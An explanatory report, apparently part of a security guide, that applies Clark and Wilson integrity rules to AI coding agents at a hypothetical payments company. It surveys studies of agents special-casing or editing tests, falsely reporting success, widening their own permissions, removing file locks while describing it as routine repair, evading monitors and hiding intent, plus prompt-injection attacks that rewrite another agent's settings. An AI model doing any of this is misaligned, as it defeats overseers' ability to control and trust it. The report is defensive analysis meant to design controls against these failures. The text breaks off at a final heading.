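Even if an employee reads a sample of the patches, the payments company will mostly run code that no person has read closely, so it depends on two of Clark and Wilson's rules. Rule C1 requires verification procedures to correctly establish that all constrained data is valid at the time they run, and rule C4 requires a log from which someone can reconstruct each change. Jha and colleagues surveyed 142 studies of AI-written software and found that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. The older integrity checks are mostly ordinary code, so they are more predictable, but each establishes something much narrower than "the code is valid".

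Suppose the agent's faulty parser fix, which reads every supplier's dates as day-first, has been merged, and the company pays its American supplier a month late.

### Whether the files have changed

A digest, or hash, is a short value computed from a file. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing one character of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. If the company keeps the digests of its approved files where the agent cannot write, a nightly job can compute new digests, compare them with the stored ones, and find any edit that bypassed the merge pipeline.

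To create a digital signature, the pipeline signs the digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that whoever held the private key signed exactly those bytes, but not whether the signer had read them.

The faulty fix passes both checks, because the files on the default branch are exactly the ones that the maintainer approved.

### Where the program came from

A provenance record describes who built a program, from what and how. One widely used framework is in-toto, which researchers published in 2019. The project's owner signs a plan that lists each step and who may perform it. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the digests of the files that went in and came out. Before installing the program, a user confirms that the right party signed each record and that, wherever one step feeds the next,

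files out of step k = files into step k + 1.

If someone swaps a file between approval and build, the file used in the build no longer matches the one that was approved. The plan works much like the permissions in rule E2. Assigning different steps to different key holders provides separation of duty.

SLSA, the supply-chain standard, uses the in-toto format for build records, which list the build platform, the source commit and the settings. It grades these records by how hard they are to forge. At the first build level, a record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted platform must generate and sign it. At the third, the platform must also keep the signing key away from the build steps that the project defines. Otherwise, if a coding agent can write those steps, its code could sign a false record of its own build.

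The provenance for the faulty fix would be complete and accurate. It would show that the agent wrote the patch, the maintainer approved it and the company's platform built that exact commit, but it would not reveal that the date was wrong. Once someone notices the late payment, the company can use these records to find every release that contained the commit and recheck the invoices those releases processed.

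### Whether the program matches its source

Reviewers read source code, but for many programs, the computer runs a file that a build process made from it. In 2020, investigators found that attackers had inserted malicious code into SolarWinds's network management product, Orion, during the build. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers. The signature was valid, and a reviewer reading the source code would not have found the malicious code.

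Reproducible builds defend against this. Developers remove anything that makes one build differ from the next, such as timestamps and the order in which the computer lists files, so that anyone with the same source, tools and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical program. If the company and an outside party build the payments service separately and get different digests, at least one of the builds has a problem. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to compromise both machines in the same way, or compromise a tool that both use, such as the compiler.

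Having a second builder rebuild the program comes closer than a signature to what Clark and Wilson wanted from a verification procedure, because the second builder does not rely on the first one's work. But this check still compares the program only with its source, so it would miss the faulty parser, which both builders would reproduce.

### Whether the behaviour is right

Tests cover only the inputs someone chose. Static analysis examines the code without running it, looking for known faulty patterns or confirming simple properties, such as the type of result the parser returns. A machine-checked proof can cover every input, but it shows only that the code meets the specification someone wrote. All three compare the code with another statement inside the company, so they check internal consistency. The faulty fix passes because no test includes the American supplier.

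An audit against requirements checks whether the software does what people need, and it is the only one of these checks that can directly establish external consistency. Suppose the parser has misread 20 of 2,000 invoices by the time of the company's quarterly audit, and the auditor draws 50 at random. The chance of drawing at least one misread invoice is only about 40%. An auditor who saw in the log that date handling had changed could draw more of the sample from foreign suppliers' invoices.

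| Check | What a pass establishes | Consistency | Result for the faulty fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest | The bytes match the recorded ones. | Internal | Pass |
| Signature | A key holder signed these bytes. | Internal | Pass |
| SLSA or in-toto record | The named parties built this program from this source. | Internal | Pass |
| Reproducible build | The program matches its source. | Internal | Pass |
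| Tests and static analysis | Some behaviour matches what developers wrote down. | Internal | Pass |
| Audit against invoices | The sampled payments match what suppliers meant. | External | Fail, if the sample includes a misread invoice |

A nightly job that ran everything except the audit could satisfy C1 only if the company's definition of "valid" left out what suppliers mean by their dates.

The company might notice the fault sooner by luck. In a non-leap year, 221 of the American supplier's possible invoice dates have a day above 12, so reading the day first gives an impossible month and the parser reports an error. Another 12 dates, such as 05/05, are the same in either order, and the parser silently misreads the remaining 132. If a developer asks the agent to stop the errors, the agent might make the parser try the month first whenever reading the day first fails. The errors would stop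 and every test would pass, but the parser would still misread the same 132 dates, and the company would have lost its clearest sign of the fault.

### Agents that satisfy the check instead of the task

That agent may have made an honest mistake. In other cases, an agent knowingly passes a check in a way that defeats its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) sorts this behaviour in software tasks into three kinds. An agent may change the tests or their expected results, write code that works only for the tests it can see, or choose its patch by reasoning about how the grader works. In one example of the second kind, an agent working on Carbon, a PHP date library, wrote logic to fit what the visible tests expected.

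It is usually hard to prove that an agent cheated, because a passing test may reflect real work. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, avoided this problem by using short programming tasks in which no correct solution could pass the visible tests, so any pass was a cheat. In half of the tasks, one test had a wrong expected value, and in the other half the tests contradicted each other.

| Model | Passed with one wrong expected value | Passed with contradictory tests |
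|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Each of these cheats was a special case, meaning code written to return the wrong answer that one test required. Ghosh recorded nine more in runs where the model had been told that an AI reviewer would read its work. In 16 of the 55 cheats, the agent read the test file and wrote the special case to fit it before running any test, so these agents were not giving up after repeated failures.

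Adding one sentence to the instructions greatly reduced cheating. On 60 tasks where Sonnet had cheated 22 times, adding "This session is recorded" reduced the number to 6, and adding "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" reduced it to 1. Success on normal tasks hardly changed. The company should add such a sentence, since doing so takes almost no effort, but should not rely on it. Ghosh tested only one model, and the effect might not last if training taught models to ignore such notices.

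Unclear requirements may make cheating more likely. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents and found far more reward hacking on ambiguous problems than on unambiguous ones. Only 9 of the 154 problems were ambiguous, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The company's date problem is ambiguous because the issue did not specify which suppliers write the month first.

Current cheating rates across models come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker's front page gives the rates for the two GPT models, Gemini 4 Neon, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the others.

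| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the order near the top is uncertain. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each scenario five times, or about 125 runs per model, so a rate of 0.8% is about one run. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also includes actions that don't involve tests. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared build cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

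If these rates carried over to the payments company, an agent that opened 30 pull requests in an afternoon would cheat on about one per afternoon at the 4.1% rate, or about one every four afternoons at the 0.8% rate. The real figures could be higher or lower, depending on how clear the company's issues are and how often its tests are wrong. Choosing a better model reduces the number of bad patches that reach the pipeline, but the pipeline still has to treat each patch as untrusted.

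### What write-protecting the tests changes

By checking file paths, the company can reject any patch that edits existing tests. This prevents the agent from changing an expected date, deleting an inconvenient test or marking it as skipped.

Protecting the test file would have prevented none of the 55 cheats that Ghosh recorded, because the agents in those runs were free to edit that file and all of them cheated in the solution code instead. The protection is still worth having, because earlier research that Ghosh cites found agents modifying tests on the same kind of impossible task, especially when they worked on whole repositories.

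User reports cannot show how common test tampering is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, 45 of which a model labelled as test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people can report only what they notice. They may miss a special case written to pass a test, because it can look like ordinary code, whereas an edited test appears in the list of changed files.

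An agent that can read a test can write code for that test alone. The company can therefore keep some tests where the agent cannot see them. *SpecBench* (2026) measures what such tests find, using the difference

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests.

For a database program, the visible tests might try three kinds of query separately, while the hidden tests combine them. Every model could pass all the visible tests on every task, yet the gap between visible and hidden test results grew as tasks became more complex. *SpecBench* calls this a reward hacking gap, but it probably also includes failures that aren't reward hacking, because code can handle each feature alone and break when a query combines them. The cause hardly matters when deciding whether to merge the code, since the code is wrong either way.

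Tests can also generate their inputs when they run, which leaves the agent no fixed inputs to special-case. Ten random dates in the American supplier's format would expose the parser with the silent fallback about 99% of the time. But whoever writes this test has to know that the supplier puts the month first. If they get the format wrong, write protection would preserve the faulty test.

To find special cases in a patch, Ghosh tried a simple rule that searched new code for values copied from the tests. It caught 20 of 44 cheats and raised no false alarms on 202 honest solutions, but it missed special cases that expressed the same condition in another way. A model that read the code caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of the honest solutions, mostly for real oddities such as trying to install a package without network access. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, models did much worse at judging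 whole-repository changes, probably because a hard-coded answer in a short function is easy to recognise, whereas a misunderstood requirement can look like normal code.

### Why the system must write the log

To satisfy C4 at the payments company, the merge pipeline and the software that runs the agent must write the log. The agent should not be able to write or edit entries, because its own account may leave out what an auditor needs.

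Ghosh's Sonnet and Opus agents cheated 52 times without once mentioning the special case while they worked. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents disclosed it in all 55 cheats. Asking takes little effort, so the company should do it, but an agent may not answer honestly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

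The written reasoning that many models produce before they act is useful, but it cannot safely replace a record of their actions. Ghosh cites 2025 research by Baker and colleagues on two kinds of cheating in coding tasks. Monitoring the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while monitoring only actions and outputs caught 60%. But when training put too much pressure on the model to satisfy the monitor, the model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. A company that buys a model cannot easily check whether its developer trained it this way, so it should treat the reasoning as a lead to follow up and base its log on recorded actions.

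A log of actions also captures events that leave no trace in the finished files. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet changed a test so that it would pass, ran the tests and then restored the original. Only the signed record of each command revealed the edit. In a smaller trial of 40 runs, Sonnet five times wrote a report that the tests passed before running them. The tests then failed, and it corrected the report each time. Sonnet also had write access to its own transcript in that trial and never tampered with it, though it never seems to have looked for the file. The case for a separate log therefore rests more on what agents omit than on frequent tampering. A separate log is also needed because an editable one would be worthless if an agent did tamper with it.

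To make a log append-only in practice, software usually links its entries. If eₖ is the kth entry and H is a hash function, each entry carries

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ).

In a hash chain, changing or deleting an earlier entry makes every later hash wrong. This fixes the weakness in Madatha's log, where each line carried a hash of only its own content. However, someone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute the chain, and removing the last few entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The company therefore has to store or sign the latest hash somewhere the agent cannot reach.

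In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar (2026) built a log of this kind and used it to measure how often a coding agent's work was checked at all. They processed 45 real sessions in which one developer at Intel used GitHub Copilot between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one message by the developer to the next, and the agent edited code in 893 of them. They estimate that 23.4% of these 893 episodes ended with no check after the last edit, with a confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. Of the 322 to-do items that the agent marked as complete after editing, 57.8% had no check between the edit and the mark.

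The study used a broad definition of a check. Compiling the code, running the changed program or opening a web page was enough, and failed checks counted too. Only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests. However, the log could not include anything the developer tested by hand outside the agent. The study shows that the problem is real, but it covered one developer and one product, so its rates may not hold elsewhere. At the payments company, the pipeline reruns the tests on every patch, so an unverified episode would do the most harm where someone accepts the agent's "done" without a merge, for example when the agent edits a spreadsheet or a live setting.

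The study also has practical lessons for C4. Of 3,548 edits the agent requested, 40 never succeeded, so a log of requests alone would list changes that did not happen. The pipeline should log the outcome of each step, including whether a test passed. The study's log took up only about a fifth of the space of the raw transcripts, and a laptop could verify the whole chain in a third of a second. The log was smaller partly because it left out file contents, so an investigator would also need the repository's history to reconstruct an edit.

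Khan and Kumar left contents out because 1,326 records in the raw transcripts, from 16 of the 45 sessions, contained text that looked like passwords or access keys. Nobody can delete a password from an append-only log unnoticed, so the company has to remove secrets before it writes an entry and replace any that get logged anyway.

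## Can an agent change the rules that bind it?

The log, the protected tests and the merge pipeline constrain an agent only if it cannot rewrite them. Rule E4 is meant to prevent such rewriting by letting only people who certify procedures, and do not run them, change permission lists. At the payments company, the agent does the work and certifies nothing, so E4 bars it from editing the lists of what it may do. The rule also bars the developer who directs the agent from widening those lists, because the developer would be setting the limits on their own work.

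### Three causes of tampering

Suppose the agent has no permission to write in the parser's directory and adds that directory to its own list of writable locations. The edit is the same whether the agent was taking the shortest route to a parser fix that a developer requested, following a prompt injection in the issue, or seeking wider access for a goal of its own.

Most of the measurements concern agents taking the shortest way to complete an ordinary request. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, call such actions "overeager" and treat them as an authorisation problem, distinct from prompt injection and lack of skill. In one of their examples, an agent given a harmless request rewrites configuration the user never mentioned.

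The evidence on using prompt injection to change an agent's settings comes mainly from demonstrations and security advisories. These show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they happen.

The evidence is weakest for agents with goals of their own. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes models acting against a user's instructions for reasons such as protecting another model, but researchers constructed the scenarios. *Instrumental Choices* tested whether agents with a legitimate task would break a policy when that helped them succeed. The adjusted violation rates were 17.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.8% for Qwen 3.5, and the violations were concentrated in a few combinations of model and task. The shortcuts served the assigned task, so they are better evidence of haste than of hidden goals.

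### A tool for editing one's own settings

Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, tested something very close to E4 in their own product, Dispach. Dispach runs AI agents and gives each one a tool for changing its configuration file. The work began after a user asked an agent to create a file in the user's home directory, where the agent had no permission to write. The agent added the directory to its list of writable locations and then created the file.

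Hossain and Mahmud sort settings into three classes:

| Class | What it decides | Examples | May the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the agent may do | Enabled tools, schedules, model settings | Yes |
| Scope | Where the agent may act and who may reach it | Writable directories, permitted senders, network address | No |
| Gate | How the system enforces the limits | Forbidden commands, the block on risky writes | No |

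The containment floor, a write-time check in the settings tool, enforces the last column for six scope and gate settings. For five of them, it rejects any new value, even a tighter one, because the tool cannot always distinguish a narrower limit from a wider one. It also rejects changes that the owner requests in conversation, because the tool cannot distinguish the owner's messages from a stranger's. Otherwise, a stranger could persuade the agent to add them to the list of permitted senders. An owner who wants wider limits has to edit the file directly.

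The experiment used eighteen requests. Six were direct requests that named the change to a protected setting. Another six were indirect requests for a result that the agent could reach most quickly by changing a protected setting. In one of these, the owner wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi network, which the agent could arrange by accepting connections from other machines. The other six were controls, which asked for legitimate changes that should succeed.

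Every request gave the agent permission to change its settings. In preliminary runs without that permission, the main model changed nothing.

Hossain and Mahmud ran the requests under six arrangements. The first had no protection. The next three relied on a prohibition in the agent's instructions. One version listed the six settings by name, another described the six forbidden effects, and the third did both. The fifth arrangement used the write-time check, but the tool descriptions did not mention it. The sixth was the product as shipped, with the check and with tool descriptions that named the protected settings.

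For each case, the researchers recorded separately whether the model attempted a protected change and whether the file contained one afterwards, using the tool and the file rather than the model's reply. Before calling any model, they confirmed that each protected setting could be changed when nothing prevented it, so that they would not mistake a fault in the tool for a model following the rules.

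The main model was GPT-5.6 Luna, which received most requests six times under each arrangement.

| Protection | Saved on indirect requests | Saved on direct requests | Attempted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 25 of 72 |
| Instructions naming the settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 10 of 72 |
| Instructions describing the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 | 19 of 72 |
| Both instructions | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 4 of 36 |
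| Write-time check | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 26 of 72 |
| Product as shipped | 0 of 35 | 0 of 36 | 25 of 71 |

Without protection, the model widened its own limits on 25 of 72 requests (35%). On the wifi request, which named no setting, it did so in five of six attempts. Every change on an indirect request did what the user had literally asked, so these results are evidence that the model will widen its limits when that is the shortest way to fulfill an ordinary request, not that it has a goal of its own. The file request from the original incident never led to a saved change in 24 attempts, which suggests that a single incident is a poor guide to where the risk lies.

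The prohibition that named the settings stopped every request that used those names, but made no difference when users described what they wanted. The prohibition that described the effects worked only on requests phrased as descriptions. Using both cut saved changes from 12 of 36 to 4 of 36 in the same run. The payments company could keep adding wordings, but its developers will always think of new ways to ask.

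The write-time check examines the change itself, so it doesn't depend on wording. With the check in place, the main model and a small one, Llama 3.2 3B, attempted a forbidden change in 65 of 167 protected requests and saved none. That result follows from the code, and the 65 attempts show that the check was tested. In a separate prompt-injection test of the same product, models attempted none of six harmful changes, so the test gave no evidence that the protection worked.

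The check didn't noticeably obstruct legitimate changes, which succeeded in 22 of 35 cases with it and 21 of 36 without protection. In a small trial, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved a protected change on 13 of 22 requests without protection. With the check, they attempted 15 protected changes in 24 requests and saved none. Hossain and Mahmud then wrote seventeen requests designed to find gaps, some with a second message that rejected the agent's refusal. GPT-5.6 Luna saved a protected change in 31 of 51 cases without protection and in none of 98 with the check.

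These rates are approximate because there were only six wordings of each kind, and repeated attempts at one wording are not independent. From the second step of each turn onward, a bug in Dispach also placed the user's message after the agent's own tool calls. Hossain and Mahmud fixed the bug after the experiment but have not yet rerun the tests. None of this affects the refusals, which ordinary code produces.

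The most important limit is that an agent with a shell, a command line for running other programs, can rewrite the configuration file without using the settings tool. Dispach also lets the agent enable the shell itself, because it classes this as a capability change. One adversarial request was for the agent to stop being denied, and the model enabled the shell in all five valid runs. A broad enough capability overrides every scope setting, so the three classes are not fully separate. Hossain and Mahmud state that anyone who relies on the check must not give the agent a shell.

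The check also implements only half of E4. It stops the agent from changing the lists, but the owner can widen them and then direct the agent to use the new access. This is unavoidable when there is only one owner. At the payments company, the platform engineer should control the file and the developer should direct the agent.

A company can test whether a product supports this arrangement. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends calling the settings interface once with a person's credential and once with the agent's, and confirming that only the person's call succeeds. It also warns that if a product merges rules from every source, a repository can grant itself rights. Accepting wider permissions only from a person's own files avoids this, but people who relied on a repository's shared rules must then approve each command until they write their own.

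### Agents that can reach around the check

Coding agents usually need a shell to build software and run tests, so the payments company cannot simply follow Hossain and Mahmud's advice. Lim and Neo's *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) suggests that agents readily use this freedom. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another AI model simulate the user and the computer from that point. The agent had to edit a particular file, but the simulated computer reported that the file was read-only. The three models tested bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs.

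An agent may interpret a read-only error as a faulty permission that needs repair, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a project instruction that forbade editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped bypassing the protection completely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 runs. In one of those runs, it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it.

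The instruction probably worked better here than in Hossain and Mahmud's experiment because the rule and the error message both described the file as read-only. This fits Qu and colleagues' finding, cited by Hossain and Mahmud, that agents match the text of a stated boundary and do not infer the limit behind it. A written rule is worth having for situations people can foresee. The exact rates are less certain because the same model simulated the computer's responses and judged the results.

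One run also shows why a company should not rely on an agent's account of what it did. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised that someone had locked the file deliberately, removed the lock and carried on without telling the user. It described each step as a routine permission repair, so an auditor reading that description would not know that the agent had removed a safeguard.

Similar behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success, each in about 2% of sessions. In some of these cases, agents merged pull requests without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved them. The platform must have allowed the unauthorised merges, so the rule against them must have existed only as an instruction. If the payments company's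 merge pipeline requires an approval recorded by the platform, a false claim of approval will not get a change merged.

Agents can also get around a limit without editing it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of action that Claude had taken on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its own web tool. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

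No permission list changed in the link-shortening cases, so E4 held as worded. The weakness was in E1, which requires the certified procedure to be the only route to the protected thing. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. Without those numbers, the report can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is.

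Anthropic responded with enforcement, switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such actions. The payments company can apply the same principle by keeping its control files where the agent's shell cannot reach them. GitHub's check on the paths in a push meets this requirement because it runs on GitHub's servers, but the agent's shell can reach a check that runs on the developer's laptop under the same account as the agent.

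### Gaps in the protection of settings files

A product may protect some of its settings files and leave others exposed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), a security advisory from February, describes such a flaw in the sandbox that confines commands run by Claude Code. The sandbox write-protected one settings file but failed to protect another if that file did not exist when the program started. Malicious code inside the sandbox could create the missing file, and its contents would take effect outside the sandbox after a restart. The advisory rates the flaw 8.8, or high severity. Version 2.1.2 fixed it, and automatic updates delivered the fix to users who had them enabled.

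A company's list of control files should consist of the paths where the program looks for them, including paths where no file exists yet. The general mistake is to protect only the files that already exist. GitHub's path check can protect both, since it blocks new files at a restricted path as well as edits to existing ones.

Another gap appears when several agents share a machine. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, reported research on this by Johann Rehberger. Rehberger had earlier shown that a prompt injection could make GitHub Copilot switch off its own approval prompts. Some vendors then stopped agents from editing their own settings, but Rehberger found that an injection could still make one agent change the settings of another, which could then remove the first agent's restrictions.

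Let W(a) be the files that agent a can write, and S(b) the files that set the limits of agent b. Stopping each agent from editing its own settings ensures only that W(a) and S(a) have no file in common. The company needs

W(a) ∩ S(b) = ∅ for every pair of agents a and b, including a = b.

If five agents share a machine, each must be blocked from changing its own settings and those of the other four. That makes 25 conditions, and protecting each agent's settings only from itself meets five of them. L3M goes beyond the individual case because it bans agents from granting themselves authority and also limits what a parent agent can grant its children. Rehberger, quoted by Willison, called for better isolation and stronger default settings in ordinary products. If each agent runs in a separate container that holds only its copy of the repository, it cannot write to another agent's settings.

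The advisory and Rehberger's research both concern outside attacks through malicious code or injected text. They describe types of flaws but do not report how often agents tamper with settings in practice.

### Changing the rules through another file

An agent that cannot edit any permission list may still be able to change what the list means. For example, Hossen's one-line edit removed a required human approval without touching the approved policy program. In another of Hossen's demonstrations, the approved file described how to deploy a service. An edit to a different file gave the service permission to write to a storage area it could previously only read. The approved file's digest did not change, so a check on that file accepted the deployment.

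To describe what an approval should cover, Hossen defines the authority set A(R, t), which contains every file in repository R that task t is configured to read. It includes the approved file and anything reached from it through local references, such as a script it calls or a settings file that the script loads. If B is the set of files whose contents the approval fixes, the approval is sound when

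A(R, t) ⊆ B,

and exact when the two sets are equal. A sound approval lapses whenever something it should cover changes. An exact one does not also lapse for unrelated edits.

Hossen's history of 5,251 commits in 20 repositories shows how the alternatives compare:

| What the approval fixes | Is it sound? | When someone must approve again |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a command | Not if the run reads any repository file | Never, whatever happens to the files |
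| One file | Only if the run reads no other file | At 246 commits, missing 296 others that mattered |
| The authority set | Yes, if the set is complete | At 542 commits |
| The whole repository | Yes | At every commit |

The 296 missed commits were ordinary development, so an agent could make such a change without trying to evade the approval. To evade it deliberately, someone would need only the write access that ordinary contributors to the other file already have.

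When a run can use one exact commit, approving that commit is simplest. The authority set matters for standing approvals, such as permission for an agent to run the deployment command all month. How often people must renew a standing approval depends on the project. In the sample, they would have had to approve again at 20 of 1,034 commits for policy programs and 131 of 277 for reusable pipeline steps. At the second rate, people would probably start approving without looking.

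A company could ask the agent to list the files, since it has already read the repository. In Hossen's June 2026 test, Codex and Claude Code calculated 61 of 62 digests correctly but were less reliable at deciding which files belonged in the set.

Of the three records that failed to cover every required file, one had a malformed digest, so a checker would have rejected it. The other two had correct digests but left out every file describing the cloud infrastructure. A checker using them would have accepted any later change to that infrastructure, because a digest doesn't show whether a file is missing from the set.

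The agents were also poor at judging whether one file was enough. Hossen gave them a form with room for a single file and a way to flag that as insufficient. They flagged it in 44 of 48 attempts at tasks that needed several files, but also in 15 of 16 attempts at a task that needed only one.

E4 gives a reason not to rely on any model to list the files, even though newer models might do so more consistently. Whoever names the authority set decides which files can change without a new approval, so an agent that leaves out a file, by mistake or on purpose, in effect gives itself permission to edit it. The checker should therefore compute the digest itself and take the set from a source it can verify.

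Hossen suggests three such sources: the deployment tool's own record of its inputs, a human-reviewed list in the repository, or a rule that covers whole directories. The directory rule is the easiest to apply, but in two of Hossen's three multi-file test cases, one necessary file was outside the directories that held the rest. The system must also run exactly the contents it checked, or someone could change the files between the check and the run.

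The same approach can cover the agent itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a coding agent that installs a software package can then do anything the package can do, so its original authorisation no longer describes it. One proposed remedy ties the agent's credentials to a digest of its instructions, model, tools and memory, and cancels them when any of these changes. Many agents add to their memory in almost every session, so including memory would cancel their credentials almost as often. The payments company could leave memory out of the digest, but it would then miss changes in behaviour caused by what the agent has stored.

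### Letting agents revise some rules

A complete ban on self-revision would also prevent useful changes. If the agent keeps breaking American dates when it fixes British ones, it could write itself a rule to test every supplier's format before opening a pull request. Making the platform engineer approve each such rule would take time, and the engineer might not know whether the rule helps.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, let agents write rules of this kind but not decide which ones to keep. When an agent's performance stalls or drops, the system records the failure, and the agent proposes a rule to prevent it. A gate outside the agent's reach then replays up to three sessions with that failure and up to two that contain work the agent had previously done well. Let Δₘ(i) be the change in measure m on session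 i, where every measure runs from 0 to 1. The gate keeps the rule only if

- the measure that the rule is meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 on at least one failed session, and
- Δₘ(i) > −0.05 for every replayed session i and every measure m.

This is a form of certification by testing. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the system kept 1,244. Of the 383 rules that failed replay, 211 (55%) had fixed the failure that prompted them but made something else worse. A gate that tested only whether a rule solved its own problem would have kept all 211. The real number of harmful side effects is probably higher, since each check covered at most two sessions of previously good work.

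The agents completed more tasks with the system than without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would produce. Tayebati and colleagues did not test the same rules without the gate, so the improvement may come from the rules rather than the gate. Total spending rose by 72%, and runs took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

The gate was much weaker when it could not replay old sessions. In those cases it checked only whether the failure became rarer over the next three sessions, and did not test for side effects. On one set of command-line tasks, where replay was never possible, it rejected nothing. A repository is better suited to replay, because the company can restore an old commit and run the task again.

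Rules that pass individually can also do harm together. In one series of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna went from slightly better than the ordinary agent to slightly worse as its active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have conflicted, or the model may have had too much text to attend to. A periodic check of the whole rule set missed the decline because it replayed only recorded failures and looked for larger drops. This is a practical example of the 1987 assurance group's objection that checking each procedure locally may not show that the whole system is valid.

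Undoing a bad rule may also take more than deleting it. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's description of itself from careful to decisive, let it build up memories, and then restored the original description. On a score for decisive behaviour, the agent went from 2.0 to 7.0 and then back only to 5.4. The share of the shift that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

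The experiment used one older model and five tasks, with another model as the judge, so the figure is only illustrative. Because Tallam deliberately kept the memories, the result suggests that a company should save and restore rules and memory together.

The main argument against using an evidence gate for permissions is that its measures reward completed tasks. A rule such as "when a file is read-only, make it writable" would have helped agents finish the work in Lim and Neo's sessions. A gate that measured only task performance could keep that rule for the same reason E4 forbids it. Tayebati and colleagues note that a company could add safety or permission measures, but the gate would detect only the violations those measures cover. The gate also has to put a rule into force to test it, so a rule that widened access would grant that access before anyone had decided whether to allow it.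 The gate's design also assumes that the agent is not trying to deceive it.

Hossain and Mahmud's classes provide a sensible dividing line, with one correction. The payments company can let the agent revise its working methods behind an evidence gate, and let it change narrow capabilities such as its schedule. The platform engineer should decide on every scope and gate setting, and on any capability broad enough to override them, such as a shell or permission to install packages. The list that assigns each setting to one of these groups needs the same protection, because an agent that could reclassify its writable directories as a working method could then widen them.

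## Where do the rules fail against an adversary that adapts?

Most agents that tried to widen their own permissions were taking a shortcut, and a check that refused the edit stopped them. An adaptive adversary learns from each refusal and tries something else. It may be an outsider who posts a series of issues containing injected instructions, or an agent pursuing a goal that the company does not want. An honest agent can have a similar effect if it revises a patch until the pipeline accepts it, because the accepted version may contain a flaw that the checks miss.

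### The price of a failed attempt

Clark and Wilson designed their rules for a workplace, where an employee caught attempting fraud can lose their job. Suppose a fraud gains G if it succeeds and costs the employee L if it fails, and the firm's checks miss it with probability q. On average, the attempt pays only if

qG > (1 − q)L.

Suppose q is 5.5%, as it might be for two fairly reliable reviewers whose misses are correlated. To be worth attempting, a fraud must then gain the employee more than 17 times what they stand to lose. Few employees make this calculation, but fear of the loss keeps attempts rare, so a check that misses one bad change in 18 can still protect a firm well. None of the nine rules states this condition.

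For an agent, L is close to zero unless the company imposes a penalty. An agent whose change is refused can submit again within a minute, and dozens of copies can work at once. An outsider who posts issues from throwaway accounts risks almost as little.

It is unclear how often today's agents work against controls in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission hook, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started subagents with permission checks switched off. These events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and served the user's task, and the monitoring found no long-running strategy to evade oversight. That result is less reassuring because Anthropic ranks the model among the most capable it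 has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. At OpenAI in July 2026, about 1,200 agents pooled what they had learned about an automatic scorer. The payments company should plan for an adaptive adversary even if most of its agents never become one.

### Unlimited attempts

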